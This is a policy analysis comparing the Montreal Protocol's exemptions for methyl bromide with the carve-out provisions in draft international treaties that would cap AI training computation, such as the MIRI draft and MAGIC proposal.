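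In July 2025 MBTOC announced that, for the first time, it had received no critical-use nominations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *47th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2025). It received none in 2026 either. The Parties therefore had no critical-use requests to consider in November of either year, and the most recent meeting on the Ozone Secretariat's list of meetings that approved exemptions is the one in 2024.

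Some farmers may still be using methyl bromide, even though applications for exemptions have ended. Only governments that applied for exemptions had to report their stocks, and TEAP suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of old, unreported stock remained in developing countries in 2024. According to TEAP's 2026 report, recent surveys found methyl bromide in uses that no exemption covers. Scientists have detected emissions of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year between 2011 and 2020 that reported consumption does not explain.

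### Quarantine and pre-shipment

Methyl bromide used to treat goods in trade has a standing exemption, as feedstock does. Governments report how much they use for this "quarantine and pre-shipment" treatment but never have to nominate the use for exemption.

A quarantine treatment, such as fumigating logs against wood-boring insects, keeps a particular pest out of a place where officials don't want it. A pre-shipment treatment takes place within 21 days before export to meet an official requirement of the importing or exporting country. For example, an exporter might fumigate nuts just before loading them because the destination country requires it.

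TEAP puts reported consumption for these purposes at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, half as much as the Parties approved for critical uses in 2005. Consumption has fallen by about 20% over the past few years but rose slightly in 2024, and production rose from 8,026 to 8,935 tonnes. India and the United States together account for almost half of consumption. More than 85% of the gas escapes into the air after treatment. Atmospheric methyl bromide fell as farms stopped using it, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019.

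Because no one reviews individual quarantine uses, how a government classifies a use can matter more than the use itself. The United States is the only country that counts some soil fumigation for nursery crops as quarantine. In 2009 TEAP reported that this fumigation used up to 1,476 tonnes. TEAP thinks the amount has since fallen but has no accurate recent figure. Canada's strawberry nursery had to justify 2.85 tonnes to an international committee for the same kind of treatment. In November 2025 TEAP told the Parties that it would discuss whether the American classification was technically justified.

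There are good reasons to keep some exemption. An insect that arrives in a shipment of timber can do lasting damage to forests, and TEAP expects many countries to need methyl bromide against specific quarantine pests for a long time. Exporters also have to follow the importing country's rules on treatment. India, for example, has required exporters to fumigate logs with methyl bromide before shipping. The *Exporter Guide for Submitting Alternatives to Methyl Bromide Treatment* (2020) reports that the European Union bans every use of the gas while Canada still requires it for some imports, and that the two set up a working group on alternatives in 2016. Some substitutes also have problems. Sulfuryl fluoride, one of the main ones, warms the climate 4,480 times as much as carbon dioxide.

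Given these difficulties, the lack of review does not fully explain the quarantine figures. But New Zealand made large cuts without being asked, reducing its consumption from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024. Exporters there now either strip the bark from logs bound for China or treat them in the ship's hold with phosphine, another fumigant. At the port of Tauranga, equipment captures 98% of the methyl bromide still used on logs. Some of the reduction only moved the fumigation to India, which agreed to treat certain shipments on arrival.

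New Zealand's exporters installed equipment to capture methyl bromide because regulators tightened the safety limits, which doubled the cost of using the gas. MBTOC's co-chair told governments at a 2025 meeting that companies elsewhere were unlikely to install such equipment unless regulation forced them to, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's record.

Pre-shipment treatment is harder to defend. It makes up about 35% of the total, or roughly 2,800 tonnes a year, and alternatives exist for most of it. TEAP has suggested that the Parties limit this part of the exemption and concentrate on quarantine. They have not done so, but use may fall for other reasons. Several countries have lowered or plan to lower the exposure limit for workers from five parts per million to one, and many ports lack room for the wider safety zones this would require. The only American producer has said that it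 will stop making methyl bromide at the end of 2026. American users, who consume about 1,600 tonnes a year, will then have to import it, draw on stocks or switch to an alternative.

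## Exceptions in proposed AI bans, compared with the ozone exemptions

No international ban on advanced AI is in force, so exceptions to one exist only in drafts. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The draft would let a technical body exempt some uses, but it sets far fewer conditions for doing so than the ozone treaty does.

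### Why the limits count computation

Developers train an AI model on chips, which process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Most proposed bans would limit the computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, that they would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time anyone can test them, the model already exists. Computation is a usable substitute because developers can estimate it in advance, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. It also requires expensive,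 specialised chips that inspectors can find and count.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, a type commonly used for AI, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24, so the ban would have applied to the training of systems already in use. The drafters set the limit low to leave a margin for error.

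People could go on running existing models, much as the ozone treaty limits the production of CFCs but not their use.

### What the drafters took from the ozone treaty

Scher and colleagues took very little from the Montreal Protocol. They mention it once, as an example of a treaty that Congress implemented by changing American law. For the article containing their exceptions, they cite arms-control precedents for the numerical limits, such as the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but none for the exceptions.

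Other AI writers cite the Protocol in general terms or prefer different models. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) lists the CFC ban among several signs that governments can regulate a dangerous technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the Protocol's success to scientific consensus, alternative technologies and help for developing countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as its strongest precedents.

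### Four drafts, four kinds of exception

Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carve-out may permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, oversees the technical body, and either country can veto a carve-out. As under the ozone treaty, an activity covered by the ban is prohibited unless the applicant obtains an exception. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

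A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. It lists the same activities but requires a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council, in which no country has a veto. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, unless it gives notice that it needs longer. Under the ozone treaty, the limit stays at zero if nobody acts on a nomination.

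The two versions also differ on research. Scher and colleagues' version permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it does not advance general abilities. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* version has no such clause.

An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), has no exceptions for particular uses. It would prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. A model like DeepSeek-V3 would become illegal to run, so users would have no stockpile of existing models to draw on. Only a new international agency could lift the limit, once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

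*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) instead proposes exempting one institution. MAGIC would be a highly secure international laboratory, and only it could train models above the limit. Companies could still build narrow AI below the limit. The laboratory would begin with narrow scientific systems, for example to find medical treatments, and share the results with all member states. It would move on to powerful general systems only if it judged its earlier ones safe enough. Under this plan, a hospital would depend on MAGIC choosing to work on its problem, rather than applying for its own exemption.

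### A hypothetical application

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model to predict which cancer drugs will work for which patients. The training run would use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the MIRI draft's limit, and would take about five weeks on 1,000 H100s.

Under Article IV(4), the Director-General would first have to consider the project safe, with no objection from the United States or China. The hospitals' government would then report the run and provide the training code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to the patient data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would each have to check that the run used only techniques on an approved list, then approve it in writing. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. TEAP only advises, and has no comparable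 power over a chemical factory.

All of these checks concern safety rather than whether patients need the model. No AI draft proposes using the essential-use test of Decision IV/25, but the test would add several questions.

| Question | What the hospitals would have to show under an ozone-style test | What the MIRI draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Why patients' health depends on the model | Nothing; medical technology is a listed example |
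| Alternatives | Why a smaller model, or a method without AI, would not work | Nothing |
| Existing stock | Why no model already trained could do the job | Nothing |
| Amount | The total computation, including trial runs | An estimate of total FLOP, but no cap on what a carve-out may allow |
| Expiry | The period in which they would use the permission | Nothing |

Hospitals would find it harder than halon users did to show that existing stock could not meet their needs, because halon stocks shrink with use, while one trained model can serve every hospital indefinitely. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The hospitals might reply that none of these models was trained on the right medical data. But adapting one could take more than 10^23 FLOP, which the draft also bans. Article IV(4)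 mentions runs above the 10^24 limit but not the 10^23 limit, so it is unclear whether the technical body could exempt the adaptation.

An end date is also harder to apply to the hospitals' model than to CFC inhalers, which soon run out. The model would still work long after the hospitals' permission to train it expired, so the end date would have to cover use as well as training, perhaps by requiring the hospitals to have the model re-tested or to delete it.

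The date of training matters because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP three years after approval would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the time of approval. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent such improvements, but an approval with no expiry date depends on those restrictions working.

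The most serious gap is that "medical technology" could mean one project or a whole category. The word "specific" suggests a single project, but the listed examples are broad activities. One decision exempting all medical models would create a standing exemption that nobody has to renew, like the one for feedstock.

One AI ban already in force has more precise exceptions. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time facial recognition and other real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and look for suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Each use needs advance approval from a court or an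 independent authority, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can begin first, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the data. These rules are much closer to an essential-use exemption than Article IV(4) is. The exceptions are also easier to limit, because a police search ends and leaves behind nothing as versatile as a trained model.

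### A tonne of gas and a trained model

The Parties to the ozone treaty could tolerate some mistakes in granting exemptions because the total harm was the sum of many small amounts. A tonne of methyl bromide does about the same damage whoever releases it, so when the Parties approved 2.85 tonnes for a Canadian strawberry nursery, they knew roughly the worst that could happen.

Harm from AI exemptions might not add up in this way. If the drafters are right about the danger, a hundred exempted models could be harmless and the next one catastrophic. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. A small overall quota would not help much if a single training run within it could cause a catastrophe.

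An exempted model can also be used for purposes other than the one that justified its exemption. Someone who obtained a copy of the hospitals' model could retrain it for another purpose, and the MIRI draft requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen chips can complete in a week. Article IV(4) has no rule on who may hold, copy or publish an exempted model. The ozone treaty has a similar problem with dealers who divert feedstock to banned uses, but they cannot copy the chemical as someone could copy a model.

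Some opponents of an exempt laboratory such as MAGIC want no exceptions. They argue that if the limit is low enough to cross safely, every country will want to cross it for its own important projects. If crossing it is unsafe, they say, it is as dangerous for an international laboratory as for a company, because neither knows how to control the result. They also expect people to accept a rule that applies to everyone more readily than one that exempts a favoured group.

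This is a strong argument against MAGIC, which is meant to eventually build the kind of system it would forbid to everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the laboratory would expand its models slowly and stop if it could not prove them safe, but that plan depends on the laboratory recognising danger in time.

The argument is weaker against the cancer model. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expect danger, so some runs above it should be safe, and a total ban would give up the benefits of those runs without reducing risk. They justify carve-outs by arguing that application-specific systems, if supervised by inspectors, can help society without bringing superintelligence closer. A narrow purpose and narrow training data are some evidence that a model's abilities will be narrow. But the Director-General would have to judge this before training, and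 the drafters count FLOP because nobody can confidently judge a model's abilities in advance.

I would not treat all their examples alike, a reader might fairly object, and the draft gives reason to distinguish them.

A self-driving system learns from road data and controls a car, so it is fairly far from general reasoning. Article VIII lists "scientific discovery" among the applications open to research, but that category is much harder to limit because AI research is itself a science.

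Other critics think ozone was too easy a problem to teach much about AI. When Tom Dlal praised the Protocol on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024, one commenter replied that CFCs came from a few plants and had easy substitutes. Another answered that a handful of companies, all in one country, build the leading AI models. Both overstate their case, because substitutes for CFCs in inhalers took many years and Chinese AI models now trail American ones by only about seven months.

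The money at stake is a better reason for caution. Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion when governments signed the Protocol, and the stock market value of the chipmaker Nvidia at $4 trillion in 2025. These figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that AI companies would clearly have more reason to seek exemptions.

### When the applicant has a veto

The United States obtained most of the methyl bromide it requested without having a veto. The MIRI draft would give both the United States and China a veto. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI and no agreement could work without them.

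One clear advantage of the arrangement is that neither country could exempt itself over the other's objection. While they distrust each other, that may be a stricter check than a vote of 198 governments. But they could trade approvals, each allowing the other a large "medical" or "safety" run. Other countries would have no vote on the deal, and their own applications would need the consent of both.

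A veto could also give an applicant leverage over the rest of the agreement. If new methods made smaller runs dangerous, the Director-General could lower the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. A government that wanted an exemption could withhold its approval until it got one.

Leaving the proposed AI ban would have harsher consequences than leaving the ozone treaty. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms might work against a small country, but it is hard to see who would enforce them against the United States or China.

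The two-thirds vote in *If Anyone Builds It* removes the formal veto, though a powerful country could still threaten to leave. Published reviews would help under either version, since TEAP's published assessments let other governments see when an American request went beyond the evidence. However, Article IV(4) does not require the technical body to publish its reasons for an exception.

### Exempting one use or relaxing the whole ban

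A carve-out lets one applicant or activity exceed a limit that still binds everyone else, whereas raising the limit to 10^25 FLOP would let every developer use more compute, whatever the purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls the requirements for raising the limit "relaxation conditions" and those for ending the agreement "termination conditions".

The two decisions need different evidence. To exempt the cancer model, the technical body would have to know about that model and its safeguards. To raise the limit for everyone, governments would need grounds to think that developers in general could handle more powerful systems. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as several years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on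 misuse.

Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. These criteria conflict. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that shows little about whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research would show more, but governments would find it much harder to agree on whether it had happened.

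Finke's solution borrows from the ozone treaties, though not from their exemptions. The 1985 convention left binding limits for later, but Finke would impose the AI limits immediately because AI advances exponentially, whereas ozone depletion was slow and "approximately linear". Governments would settle the conditions for relaxing the limits later. A new organisation would propose these conditions within five years, and the member states would have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest data-centre construction so far has taken.

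Finke acknowledges that developers who expect a fixed-term ban to lapse can spend the time preparing to expand. The dated exit plans for CFC inhalers had the opposite effect, because the date ended the exemption and not the ban. Under Finke's plan, the ban would apparently lapse if governments could not agree to extend it, so its supporters would have to win agreement again.

Exemptions could also relax a ban without anyone deciding to relax it, much as the first American exemptions for methyl bromide did. If the technical body approved enough large "medical" and "scientific" models, the 10^24 limit could stay in the treaty while most of the developers it was meant to restrain exceeded it. Governments could guard against this by capping the total computation exempted each year, though the cap would not make any individual model safe.
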